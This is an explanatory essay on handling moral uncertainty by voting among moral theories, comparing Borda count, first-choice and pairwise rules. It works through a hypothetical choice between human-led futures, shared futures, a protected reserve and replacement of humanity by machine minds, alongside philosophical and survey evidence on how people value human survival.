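# Ranking-based voting across moral theories and the survival of humanity

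## Moral uncertainty treated as a vote among theories

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. It differs from empirical uncertainty, the kind a doctor has when she does not know whether a drug will work. The modern literature on how to act under moral uncertainty is small. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord found only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the problem at length.

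One family of answers treats the decision as an election among moral theories. Each theory the decision-maker takes seriously ranks the options, and its ranking gets more weight the more likely she thinks the theory is to be true. This approach is appealing when one of the options is human extinction. Suppose most of the theories she takes seriously rank extinction last, while a minority rank it first, provided that machine minds with better lives replace humanity. A vote seems to keep the minority's first choice from winning, but whether it does, and how reliably, depends on the counting rule and on which options are included.

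### Credence and choiceworthiness

*Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an introductory essay written for the forum LessWrong, describes Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry and would enjoy the fish about twice as much. Even if he knew everything about how the meal harms the fish, he might still not know whether fish suffering matters morally. He thinks it 25% likely that it matters, at a tenth of the value of human experience, and 75% likely that it does not matter at all. These percentages are his credences in two moral theories.

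Each theory also gives each meal a choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The first theory gives the fish curry −90 and the tofu curry 5; the second gives them 10 and 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, choiceworthiness can include considerations other than good consequences, such as who performs the act, so theories based on duties or rights can assign it too.

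With both sets of numbers in hand, Devon can work out the expected choiceworthiness of each meal by multiplying its score on each theory by his credence in that theory and adding the results:

- fish curry: 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15
- tofu curry: 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 5 = 5

The tofu wins, even though Devon thinks it three times as likely as not that the fish is the better choice.

Some philosophers think Devon ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, and that his uncertainty makes no difference. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of a diner who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but is not certain. Ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake of some kind even if animals turn out not to count, because it is worse on one of her theories and better on neither. That is hard to deny,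 and it is enough to show that moral uncertainty can matter to what someone should choose. The book calls one option more "appropriate" than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer it.

### Theories without a common scale

Devon's sum works only because his theories supply a lot of information. First, each theory has to specify how much better one meal is than another. A theory that specifies the sizes of the differences between options is called an interval-scale theory. Its numbers work like degrees of temperature, in that multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the theory unchanged. If a theory ranks gambles consistently, we can work out the sizes of the differences from those rankings. For example, if a utilitarian theory ranks saving one person for certain as exactly as choiceworthy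 as a 50% chance of saving two others, then the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two.

An ordinal theory ranks options but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Any set of numbers in the right order represents it equally well, so there are no definite values to average. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is plausibly ordinal. On this reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is wider.

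The second requirement is a common scale for comparing units across theories. Devon has one, because both of his theories value his enjoyment of the meal equally. If he didn't, the verdict would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. He could multiply the second theory's numbers by 100 without changing anything in that theory, and the fish curry would then beat the tofu curry by 727.5 to 376.25.

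Many pairs of theories seem to be in this position. Under a rights-based theory it is wrong to kill one person to save fifty, and under utilitarianism it is wrong not to. MacAskill and colleagues find no intuitive answer to the question of which theory makes the stakes higher, and it is difficult to see what could settle it.

Even similar moral theories can lack a common scale of value. Prioritarianism is like utilitarianism except that it gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both theories imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but the exchange rate between their units varies with the age of the people saved. In the book's example, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. The utilitarian counts years lived, and the prioritarian takes their square root. If both women are 16, saving the second adds 25 −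 16 = 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, an exchange rate of nine to one. If both are 64, the utilitarian figure is still 9 but the prioritarian figure is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the rate is nearer seventeen to one (the book rounds the difference to 0.5 and gets eighteen).

Several philosophers concluded from such problems that moral uncertainty could not be weighed at all. James Hudson called hedging between theories "quite impossible", and Edward Gracely advised people to find the theory most likely to be right and act on it. MacAskill and colleagues reject this conclusion. They propose maximising expected choiceworthiness where theories share a scale, and using a voting rule where theories give only rankings. They do not recommend counting ranks where the sizes of the differences between options are available, because that discards information.

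### Theories as voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine many individual preferences or judgments into one collective decision. Voting is the branch that uses only rankings, with no measure of how strongly anyone feels. Someone whose moral theories are all ordinal also has only rankings to work with, because each theory orders the options without measuring how much better one is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists decision-making under normative uncertainty among the problems to which theorists have applied the field's results. The theories are treated as voters and the options as candidates, and the outcome is a ranking of the options by how appropriate they are.

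The analogy with voting is imperfect because citizens usually have one vote each, whereas a theory should weigh more the more credible it is. A closer parallel is a weighted vote like the one used in the European Council. For two options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule that multiplies each vote (+1 or −1) by its weight and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. A more awkward difference is that election theorists generally assume the same kind of information from every voter, while a person unsure about morality may know how much better one option is than another under one theory but only how the options rank under a different theory.

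Designers of elections worry about voters who misreport their preferences to get a better result. This problem doesn't arise with moral theories, because the decision-maker already knows how each theory ranks the options.

### Four ways of counting

MacAskill and colleagues have a three-option case that shows how the main rules work. Julia is a judge who is very confident that the accused man is innocent. If she acquits him, the crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a later court will acquit him, with a much smaller risk of a riot. If she convicts, the crowd will go home. Writing ">" for "ranks above", her credences are:

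- 35% in a form of utilitarianism: convict > retrial > acquit
- 34% in a form of common-sense morality: retrial > acquit > convict
- 31% in a duty-based theory: acquit > retrial > convict

The simplest rule is to follow the most credible theory, which the literature calls My Favorite Theory. Julia's is utilitarianism, so she convicts.

First-choice voting, which the book calls My Favorite Option, picks the option most likely to be best. It adds up, for each option, the credences of the theories that rank it first, much as most national elections count votes. Conviction wins again, with 35% against 34% and 31%. The two rules can give different answers when several theories rank the same option first. Someone might have 40% credence in a theory that forbids a killing, and 30% in each of two slightly different forms of utilitarianism that require it. Their favourite theory then forbids the killing,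 but they have 60% credence that the killing is right.

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole of each ranking. In its familiar form an option gets one point from a theory for every option ranked below it. With *n* options the top one gets *n* − 1 points, the next *n* − 2, and so on down to 0. One multiplies the points by the credence in the theory and sums over theories:

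Borda score of A = Σ credence in T × (number of options T ranks below A)

The second form subtracts the options ranked above:

Borda score of A = Σ credence in T × (number T ranks below A − number T ranks above A)

For the retrial, the first form gives 0.35 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.34. The second gives 0.35 × 0 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.68.

| Option | Options below | Options below minus options above |
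|---|---|---|
| Convict | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| Retrial | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Acquit | 0.96 | −0.08 |

The retrial wins under both forms of the score. When no theory ranks two options level, the two forms always put the options in the same order, because the second score is twice the first minus (*n* − 1). They can disagree when there are ties. Under the first form, a theory that ranks all three of Julia's options level gives no points, while a theory with a strict ranking gives three. Under the second form, every theory's points add up to zero, whether or not it has ties. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the second form because they think a theory should not gain or lose voting power merely for ranking some options level.

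Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. An option beats a rival if the theories that rank it higher have more combined credence than the theories that rank it lower. An option that beats every rival is the pairwise majority winner, or Condorcet winner, after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet. The retrial beats conviction by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%, so it wins here too. The Borda count adds up an option's support across all its contests, which gives the retrial 0.65 + 0.69 = 1.34, whereas pairwise majority depends only on whether the option wins each contest.

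This is why the two can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an election with 21 voters and four candidates in which three rules pick three winners:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C > D |
| 5 | A > C > B > D |
| 7 | B > D > C > A |
| 6 | C > B > D > A |

A has the most first-place votes, 8, although the other 13 voters rank it last. C beats each of the others head to head. But B has the highest Borda score, 44 to C's 38, because it loses to C by only 11 to 10 and beats D by 21 to 0.

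Pairwise majority voting sometimes yields no winner. If three equally credible theories rank three options as x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two to one.

Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy five conditions at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method must handle any combination of rankings, produce a consistent overall ranking, respect unanimity, compare any two options only by how the voters rank those two, and make nobody a dictator. Pairwise majority fails the consistency condition, as the cycle shows. The Borda count and first-choice voting both let the ranking of two options depend on how voters rank a third. Following the most credible theory makes that theory the dictator for any given set of credences.

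With only two options, the Borda count, first-choice voting and pairwise majority all reduce to the same weighted majority vote. They can give different results only when there are three or more options.

### The two worked cases

The main worked case has four options. In a human-led future (H), people stay in charge of the world. In a shared future (S), people and machine minds run it together. In a protected reserve (P), machine minds run it and humanity lives on in a part set aside for it. Replacement (R) ends humanity and puts machine minds with better lives in its place. The decision-maker divides her credence among four theories, whose rankings reflect how much weight each gives to people's rights, the ban on killing and total welfare.

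| Moral theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Rights view | 27% | H > S > P > R |
| Common-sense view | 25% | S > H > P > R |
| Welfare view that forbids killing | 13% | P > S > H > R |
| Total welfare view | 35% | R > P > S > H |

The case is hypothetical, and its credences are illustrative, not estimates of how likely each theory is to be true or how many philosophers hold it. Only the pattern of credences matters. One theory, with 35% of the credence, ranks replacement first. The theories with the other 65% all rank it last but split three ways over what would be best.

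A smaller case leaves out the reserve and has only two theories. One has 55% credence and ranks H > S > R, and the other has 45% credence and ranks R > S > H.

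## How moral theories rank human survival and replacement

Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think human extinction would be a tragedy but agree less on why. The reasons matter in a vote among moral theories because they determine which outcomes a theory ranks last. If extinction is bad because people would die, dying out peacefully may be no worse than surviving. Happy machine minds could make up for the loss, however, if extinction is bad because the future would contain no happiness.

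### Different ways for humanity to end

Humanity could end because something kills everyone, or because people have fewer and fewer children until nobody is left. In either case, machine minds might replace humanity, or nothing might. People arguing about "extinction" often treat these four outcomes as one.

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for replacing humanity with artificial successors, but not through force or suicide. The wrongness of murder is therefore not an objection to his conclusion. He has in mind a generation that raises artificial successors instead of children, or a population that shrinks gradually.

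The word "humanity" is also ambiguous. The paper *'Humanity'* points out that philosophers writing about extinction use the term in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. It could refer to a biological species or to a civilisation that other beings might carry on. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* distinguishes creating an AI "successor species" from people uploading their own minds to computers, an idea raised by the investor Peter Thiel. If an uploaded person is still the same person, uploading everyone might not end humanity. In the four-option case, replacement means that the machine minds are new individuals.

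### Rights and rational agency

Rights-based theories forbid killing one person even to save many, so they rank a violent replacement at or near the bottom, however good the machines' lives would be. Taking people's land and energy for the machines raises a similar objection. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that duty-based theories often forbid redistributing other people's possessions, while considering it admirable but optional to give away one's own.

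A rights violation is much harder to find if everyone freely decides not to have children, because nobody dies early and people who never exist have no rights to violate. A theory that only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden might then permit all four options and rank them equally. To get the ranking H > S > P > R, a rights-based theory needs something more, such as a right of each human generation to govern itself and to have successors of its own kind.

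Kantian ethics might give another reason to avoid extinction, because it attaches special value to rational agents. In a paper whose abstract was published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction would be bad. He wants an alternative to the utilitarian explanation, on which postponing extinction matters if it increases net happiness. One of his objections is that a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, yet losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one much less so.

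If rational activity is what matters, an empty world is a great loss. But machine minds could also reason, make plans and act on principle, so the value of rational activity is not a reason against replacing humans with them. A Kantian who ranks replacement last must rely on the wrongness of killing or coercing people, or on some value specific to human beings.

### Contractualism

Contractualism holds, roughly, that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this idea in *What's wrong with human extinction?* She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

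- it would prevent millions of people from being born
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation
- it would cause existing people pain or death
- it would cause various psychological traumas

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Particular people could make those complaints on their own behalf, but nobody exists who could complain of never having been born.

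A violent replacement therefore does very badly under contractualism. With a gentle one, the only ground for objection is the distress of the last generations, and Shiller thinks they needn't be distressed, since they would have the company of each other and of their artificial progeny. He may be too optimistic, because people who wanted grandchildren, or who hoped others would continue their work, could be miserable even if they lived comfortably. If he is right, though, contractualism gives little reason to rank gentle replacement below a human future. It gives no reason to rank it above one either, because machine minds that don't exist yet can't complain about not being created.

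In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute a claim they attribute to both Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, that the loss of potential people with good lives is no part of what makes extinction wrong. If they are right, extinction without successors becomes harder to defend. But potential machine minds could then matter in the same way as potential humans, and there could be far more of them, so the argument might also strengthen the case for replacing humanity with machine minds.

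Contractarian theories base morality on the terms that self-interested parties would agree to, so their ranking depends on the parties' bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom say that humans might be entitled to a large share of resources if they were much more powerful than digital minds, but they worry that this comes close to "might makes right". This entitlement would also protect humanity only while humans remained more powerful.

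### Person-affecting views

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On a strict version of this person-affecting view, we have duties to the people who already exist and no reason to create new ones, however happy they would be. The prospect of billions of contented machine minds is then no reason to replace humanity, and a replacement that kills or impoverishes living people is clearly bad.

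But the strict view doesn't favour humanity's survival for its own sake. If living people would be most comfortable in a world where machines did all the work and nobody had children, the view would favour that world.

A person-affecting view's verdict can also change once machine minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the complications from person-affecting principles then disappear, because the machines are now among those whose happiness counts. A digital mind running on fast enough hardware might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, so extra resources could benefit it far more than they would benefit a human. Someone with a strict person-affecting view could therefore oppose creating such minds but, if they came to exist anyway, be under pressure to give them most of what humans own.

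Few people accept the strict view, partly because it implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Milder versions give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. On asymmetric versions, we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. Some asymmetric views also require that the future contain more happiness than misery overall, so they might favour creating happy machines to offset suffering elsewhere. We therefore can't infer where a theory ranks replacement just from the label "person-affecting".

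### The value of humanity's continuation

Some philosophers think humanity's existence matters beyond the happiness of the people in it. Fanciullo reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists now base our reasons to prevent extinction partly on such values. The position can appeal to people who think adding happy lives is morally neutral, because it lets them oppose extinction without treating each missing birth as a loss. Frick is among those who have tried to combine the two views.

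Moral theories on which humanity has value beyond happiness provide the most reliable case against replacement. On these theories, the loss of humanity is bad even if it is peaceful, and the machines' happiness doesn't make up for it. The ranking of the other three options depends on what is valuable about humanity. If it is the survival of the species, a protected reserve might be enough. If it is people shaping their own history, a reserve seems a poor substitute for a human-led future. If it is science, art and accumulated knowledge, machine minds could perhaps continue all three, which would weaken the objection to replacement.

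A related view allows people to favour their own community or species over outsiders with equally strong claims. States already do this when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom think the view needs careful scrutiny, because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They also note that favouritism based on social ties might extend more strongly to machines that work with us as advisers and assistants than to human strangers abroad. That would be a reason to prefer a shared future to a human-led one.

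### Total utilitarianism and the argument for replacement

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being they contain. Human existence isn't bad in itself on this view, but humans use resources that might produce more well-being elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and describe several ways digital minds could become one. They could need few resources to run, be quick to copy, and might feel pleasures more intense than any human brain allows. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Using that energy for the person would then mean forgoing 120 months of digital life.

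The total welfare view therefore ranks the four options R > P > S > H. Every resource reserved for humans lowers the total, so the best outcome leaves them none, and the next best leaves them a small reserve. Shulman and Bostrom draw the implication that if super-beneficiaries already existed and everyone complied with a simple utilitarian rule, we should give the super-beneficiaries everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful." They do not recommend this, and instead propose a compromise in which humans keep a small fraction of a vastly richer world.

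The human-led future's low rank depends on an assumption about how people would use their control. A human government could create enormous numbers of happy digital minds and keep only a very small share of the resources for humans. A total utilitarian would then rank a human-led future much higher, and might even prefer it to a replacement that wasted resources.

Shiller's case for replacement doesn't require total utilitarianism. He begins with a principle that many people accept: we should not improve our own lives when future generations would lose far more than we gain. The principle applies even when our choice changes who will be born. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own economic gain, even if the people who suffered from it would never have existed otherwise.

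Shiller then argues that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept its positive counterpart, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low. The view that harming is worse than failing to help seems to do little to separate the two principles if our choices determine who exists, because we can then do little to raise or lower the well-being of any particular future person. We can only bring about a better-off group or a worse-off one, so a duty to avoid the worse-off group looks very much like a duty to choose the better-off one. Shiller adds that if harms to the future counted and benefits didn't, we might have to reject almost every major policy, since nearly all do some harm in the long run.

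Shiller then argues that human lives fall well below the best possible, because evolution shaped our bodies and minds for survival, not happiness. We age, get sick, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. If we could design artificial beings that lacked these problems and used resources more efficiently, we could greatly improve the lives of future generations by making these beings our successors. Shiller compares this to a principle Julian Savulescu defended, that prospective parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life.

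Shiller calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do, but he leaves open whether it is a duty and says that reproductive rights may ultimately permit people to have human children. On his account, replacement could rank first and still be optional.

Shiller considers the objection that hardship gives life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever hardships improved their lives, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of cancer and cruelty by chance. Another objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks that repairing a body nobody designed for repair would be harder than starting afresh, and that human bodies would still need food and space.

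The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial beings could be more diverse than we are, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities if the species had value in itself. Those communities would be the protected reserve, so the leading argument for replacement is compatible with keeping some humans alive. Someone persuaded by it might rank the reserve very close to replacement or even above it.

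Shiller lists more useful ways to resist the argument than these three objections. A sceptic might deny that artificial minds can exist, or that we could ever know they did. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, who gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. This makes it hard to deny outright that artificial minds can exist, but it doesn't tell us whether the particular machines that replaced us would be conscious or happy. A total utilitarian would rank replacement by unconscious machines equal to no replacement at all, because unconscious machines have no wellbeing.

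A sceptic could also say that humans have some value that artificial beings can't reproduce. Shiller considers naturalness as a candidate and finds it ad hoc. That seems fair, but it doesn't address the idea that people may reasonably care about the continuation of something they belong to, as they care about their own families without thinking them the best. Shiller treats such attachment as a bias similar to racism or sexism. If it is a legitimate reason, then ending humanity is not a small sacrifice for us, and his principle no longer supports replacement.

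His third exit is to hold that we owe little to future generations. He calls this an extreme view with few adherents.

### Views that aim to end suffering

Some people would prefer extinction with no successors. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes philosophical pessimists, who believe human life involves so much suffering that it would be better for our species not to exist, and some radical environmentalists, who believe only our extinction can save what is left of nature. Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong or harmful to bring people into existence, also tends to favor extinction, though an antinatalist can consistently oppose killing anyone already alive. Negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how little suffering they contain and gives no weight to happiness.

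The four-option case doesn't include an empty world, so these theories have to rank futures that all contain minds. A negative utilitarian would rank replacement first if the machines could not suffer, but might rank it last if there were trillions of them and a small proportion had terrible lives, even if the average machine was far happier than the average human. "Machine minds with better lives" could describe either case. An environmentalist might like replacement or the reserve, since both could return land to nature, but would dislike machines that covered the planet in data centres.

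### How the description changes the ranking

The table compares a continued human-led future with three ways humanity could end, under each main type of moral theory. The comparison assumes that human lives are good on balance, that any successors are conscious and have much better lives, and that machine minds do not exist yet.

| Type of theory | Replacement by killing | Replacement by voluntary childlessness | Voluntary childlessness, no successors |
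|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based | Worse | About level | About level |
| Contractualist | Worse | About level, unless the last people suffer | About level, unless the last people suffer |
| Strict person-affecting | Worse | Depends on living people's comfort | Depends on living people's comfort |
| Humanity valued for its own sake | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Total utilitarian | Better, if the gains outweigh the deaths | Better | Worse |
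| Negative utilitarian | Depends on how much successors suffer | Depends on how much successors suffer | Better |

The second row would be less favourable to voluntary childlessness if Beard and Kaczmarek are right about potential people. The total utilitarian row shows most clearly why "extinction" is too vague to rank, since total utilitarianism can rank humanity's end first or last depending on what follows it.

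In the four-option case, whether replacement is violent or gentle can change the winner. The welfare view that forbids killing, with 13% of the credence, ranks replacement last only because it involves killing. If replacement happened through voluntary childlessness, this view would presumably rank the options R > P > S > H, as the total welfare view does, and theories with 48% of the credence would then rank replacement first. The common-sense view, with 25%, might still rank it last out of loyalty to humanity. The rights view, with 27%, would then decide the outcome. If it still ranked replacement last, replacement would lose to each of the other options by 52% to 48%. If it ranked all four options equally because no rights were violated, replacement would beat each of the others by 48% to 25%. Replacement would also win a Borda count that scores each option by the number of options ranked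 below it minus the number ranked above it, with 0.69 against 0.27 for the shared future.

The rankings in the four-option case therefore apply to a replacement that kills people or is forced on them. Applying them to a gentle replacement would require checking each theory again.

A peaceful shared future could also lead to humans being replaced, even if no theory ranks replacement first. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that pays humans and digital minds equally. If the digital population grew fast enough, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live on. Preventing this would require either favouring humans or limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, and many people who value equality and reproductive freedom would be uncomfortable with both.

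### What surveys have found

Psychologists have asked the public about extinction, though mostly about extinction without successors. In Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. Other participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst also said whether the difference was larger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

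Some participants read a version in which the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. In another version, humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived.

| Sample | Version | Ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best | Of these, thought the last gap larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | Standard | 83% of 257 | 23% |
| British public | Sterilisation | 83% of 252 | 47% |
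| British public | Utopia | 87% of 248 | 77% |
| US public | Standard | 88% of 164 | 19% |
| US public | Sterilisation | 92% of 167 | 29% |
| US public | Utopia | 90% of 175 | 67% |
| Oxford students | Standard | 66% of 99 | 37% |
| Oxford students | Utopia | 85% of 97 | 77% |

Most people ranked extinction last even when nobody died, which suggests they didn't care only about killing. But the sterilisation was a catastrophe that people hadn't chosen, so this result doesn't show what participants think of a voluntary and gradual end. The ranking was also much more stable than participants' judgments about the size of the gaps between outcomes. Among the British participants, the share who thought the last gap was larger rose from 23% to 77% when they read about a utopian future.

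Respondents in the American sample gave little support to total utilitarianism's implication that adding happy people improves the world. Their average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint of a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better").

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In two US samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% said bad, and just under 7% of each said good. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, 70% said bad and 9% said good. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of each sample chose neither, so a fair number of people apparently don't rank extinction at the bottom. The reasons participants most supported for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect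 future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Most had assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering. They thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both were bad.

These answers don't measure support for replacement, since someone who thinks extinction would be good might want an empty planet, and someone who thinks it would be bad might change their mind if told about happy successors. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a 2025 poll of 1,509 US adults, comes a little closer to measuring it. In that poll, 69% said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. This suggests resistance to both replacement and the protected reserve, because machines run the world in both.

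The clearest claim about how many people favour replacement is anecdotal. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says, in a press essay quoted by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, that few people hold this belief but they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence."

### Why popularity is weak evidence for credence

The number of people who believe a moral theory is evidence for it only if they have some ability to tell whether it is true and reach their views at least partly independently. A thousand people who copied their answer from one book provide little more evidence than the book does. A theory that 35% of people believe in a survey should therefore not automatically get a credence of 35%.

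Everyone in these surveys is human, so their answers about replacement have a common source of error. Shiller expects beings attached to their own existence to resist his conclusion whether or not it is sound. People who build AI may be attached to what they build, which could bias them the other way. Widespread agreement has also been wrong before, as when professionals widely thought it ethical to sterilise people for eugenic reasons.

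Surveys also record responses to scenarios, whereas a vote among theories requires credences in the theories themselves. People often respond without any general theory in mind, and two people can rank extinction last for reasons that imply opposite verdicts on replacement. One might value humanity itself, while the other might want the future to be as happy as possible. Their agreement about extinction is no help in dividing credence between those two theories.

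Popularity still deserves some weight. If nearly everyone who thinks carefully about a theory finds its implications monstrous, that is a reason to suspect that one of its premises is false. Shiller says that readers can treat his argument as a *reductio*, concluding that one of its assumptions must be wrong because its conclusion is so hard to accept. Ethicists disagree about how much weight to give such reactions, and survey figures can't settle the question.

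### How far the pattern holds

If replacement means killing people, there is good support for the claim that many theories rank extinction near the bottom and few rank replacement first. Rights-based, contractualist and person-affecting theories, and those that value humanity for its own sake, all rank such replacement low for different reasons, so the claim holds up fairly well even if any one of them is wrong. If humanity dies out by choice, there is much less support for saying that many theories rank extinction near the bottom. In that case, only the theories that value humanity's continuation reliably object to replacement, and several of the others are indifferent.

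The second half is also less secure than it appears from a count of theories. Total utilitarianism ranks replacement first when the successors are happy enough. A theory whose only requirement is to choose the best-off successors could do the same, and so could negative utilitarianism if machines don't suffer. Someone who gives each of these a modest credence could end up with a large share of her credence in theories that favour replacement, even if she thinks total utilitarianism is probably false.

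## The case for the Borda count as a protection

How much credence replacement needs to win a vote depends on the counting rule. In the four-option case, first-choice voting recommends replacement once the total welfare view has more than about 29% of the credence, if the other three theories keep their relative shares. The Borda count requires about 58%.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the Borda count as the default rule for someone whose moral theories only rank options. Their argument grew out of MacAskill's 2016 article in the journal *Mind* and is not specifically about extinction. It rests on a few examples and on general conditions that they think any acceptable rule must meet.

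### What first-choice rules ignore

If the judge Julia used first-choice voting or followed the most credible theory, she would convict a man she believes is innocent, although theories with 65% of her credence rank conviction last. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the retrial is almost as likely as conviction to be the best option (34% against 35%), and that Julia is certain it is at least second best. It seems very plausible that this certainty should outweigh a difference of one percentage point. Neither rule takes it into account, because both use only first choices.

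Both rules also pick replacement in the four-option case, where the credence opposed to it is split among three theories. Those theories all rank replacement last, but the result under both rules would be the same if the theories ranked it second.

Election theorists call this vote splitting. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) illustrates it with a simplified version of the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump first, 35% rank Kasich first with Trump second, and 25% rank Rubio first with Kasich second. Trump wins on first choices, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that Kasich would otherwise get. The human-led future, the shared future and the reserve take first-place votes from one another in the same way. If all three theories opposed to replacement had ranked the shared future first,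 it would have won by 65% to 35%. It seems wrong for humanity's survival to depend on whether the theories that favour it agree on which form of survival is best.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises a different objection to following the most credible theory. He argues that, over a series of choices, it can lead someone to do worse in expected moral value according to every theory she has any credence in. He thinks the same is true of first-choice voting and the Borda count, so the objection doesn't favour any of the three methods.

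### The Borda count in the four-option case

With four options, a Borda count gives three points for first place and none for last.

| Option | Rights view (27%) | Common-sense view (25%) | Welfare view that forbids killing (13%) | Total welfare view (35%) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led future (H) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Shared future (S) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.90 |
| Protected reserve (P) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.61 |
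| Replacement (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.05 |

The shared future's score, for example, is 0.27 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.13 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.90. It wins with only a quarter of the first-choice credence because no theory ranks it last and most rank it first or second. Replacement drops from first place to last.

Now suppose the decision-maker reads a good argument for the total welfare view and gives it more credence, shrinking the other three in proportion. Let *t* be the total welfare view's share. The scores are then:

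- H = 2.215 × (1 − *t*)
- S = 2.385 × (1 − *t*) + *t*
- P = 1.4 × (1 − *t*) + 2*t*
- R = 3*t*

Each number multiplying (1 − *t*) is the weighted average of the points an option gets from the three theories opposed to replacement. For the reserve, this average is (0.27 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.13 × 3) ÷ 0.65 = 1.4.

| Credence in total welfare view | H | S | P | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.44 | 1.90 | 1.61 | 1.05 | Shared future |
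| 45% | 1.22 | 1.76 | 1.67 | 1.35 | Shared future |
| 55% | 1.00 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.65 | Protected reserve |
| 60% | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.80 | Replacement |

The shared future wins until the total welfare view reaches about 49.6%. The reserve then wins up to about 58.3%, and replacement wins beyond that. Humanity survives in the reserve, but machine minds run the world, so the Borda count protects human survival up to a higher percentage than it protects human control.

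### Why a compromise can beat a majority

When the decision-maker's credence in the total welfare view, *t*, is between 50% and 58.3%, they think replacement is more likely than not to be the best option, but the Borda count still recommends the reserve. This is because the total welfare view ranks replacement one place above the reserve, while the other theories rank the reserve an average of 1.4 places above replacement. Replacement scores higher than the reserve only when *t* × 1 is greater than (1 − *t*) × 1.4, which is when *t* is above 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 58.3%.

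The same calculation gives thresholds of about 54.4% for the shared future and 42.5% for the human-led future. The threshold is highest for a compromise that the theory favouring replacement ranks second and the other theories rank far above replacement. If all three opposing theories had ranked the reserve first, replacement would have needed more than 75% to beat it.

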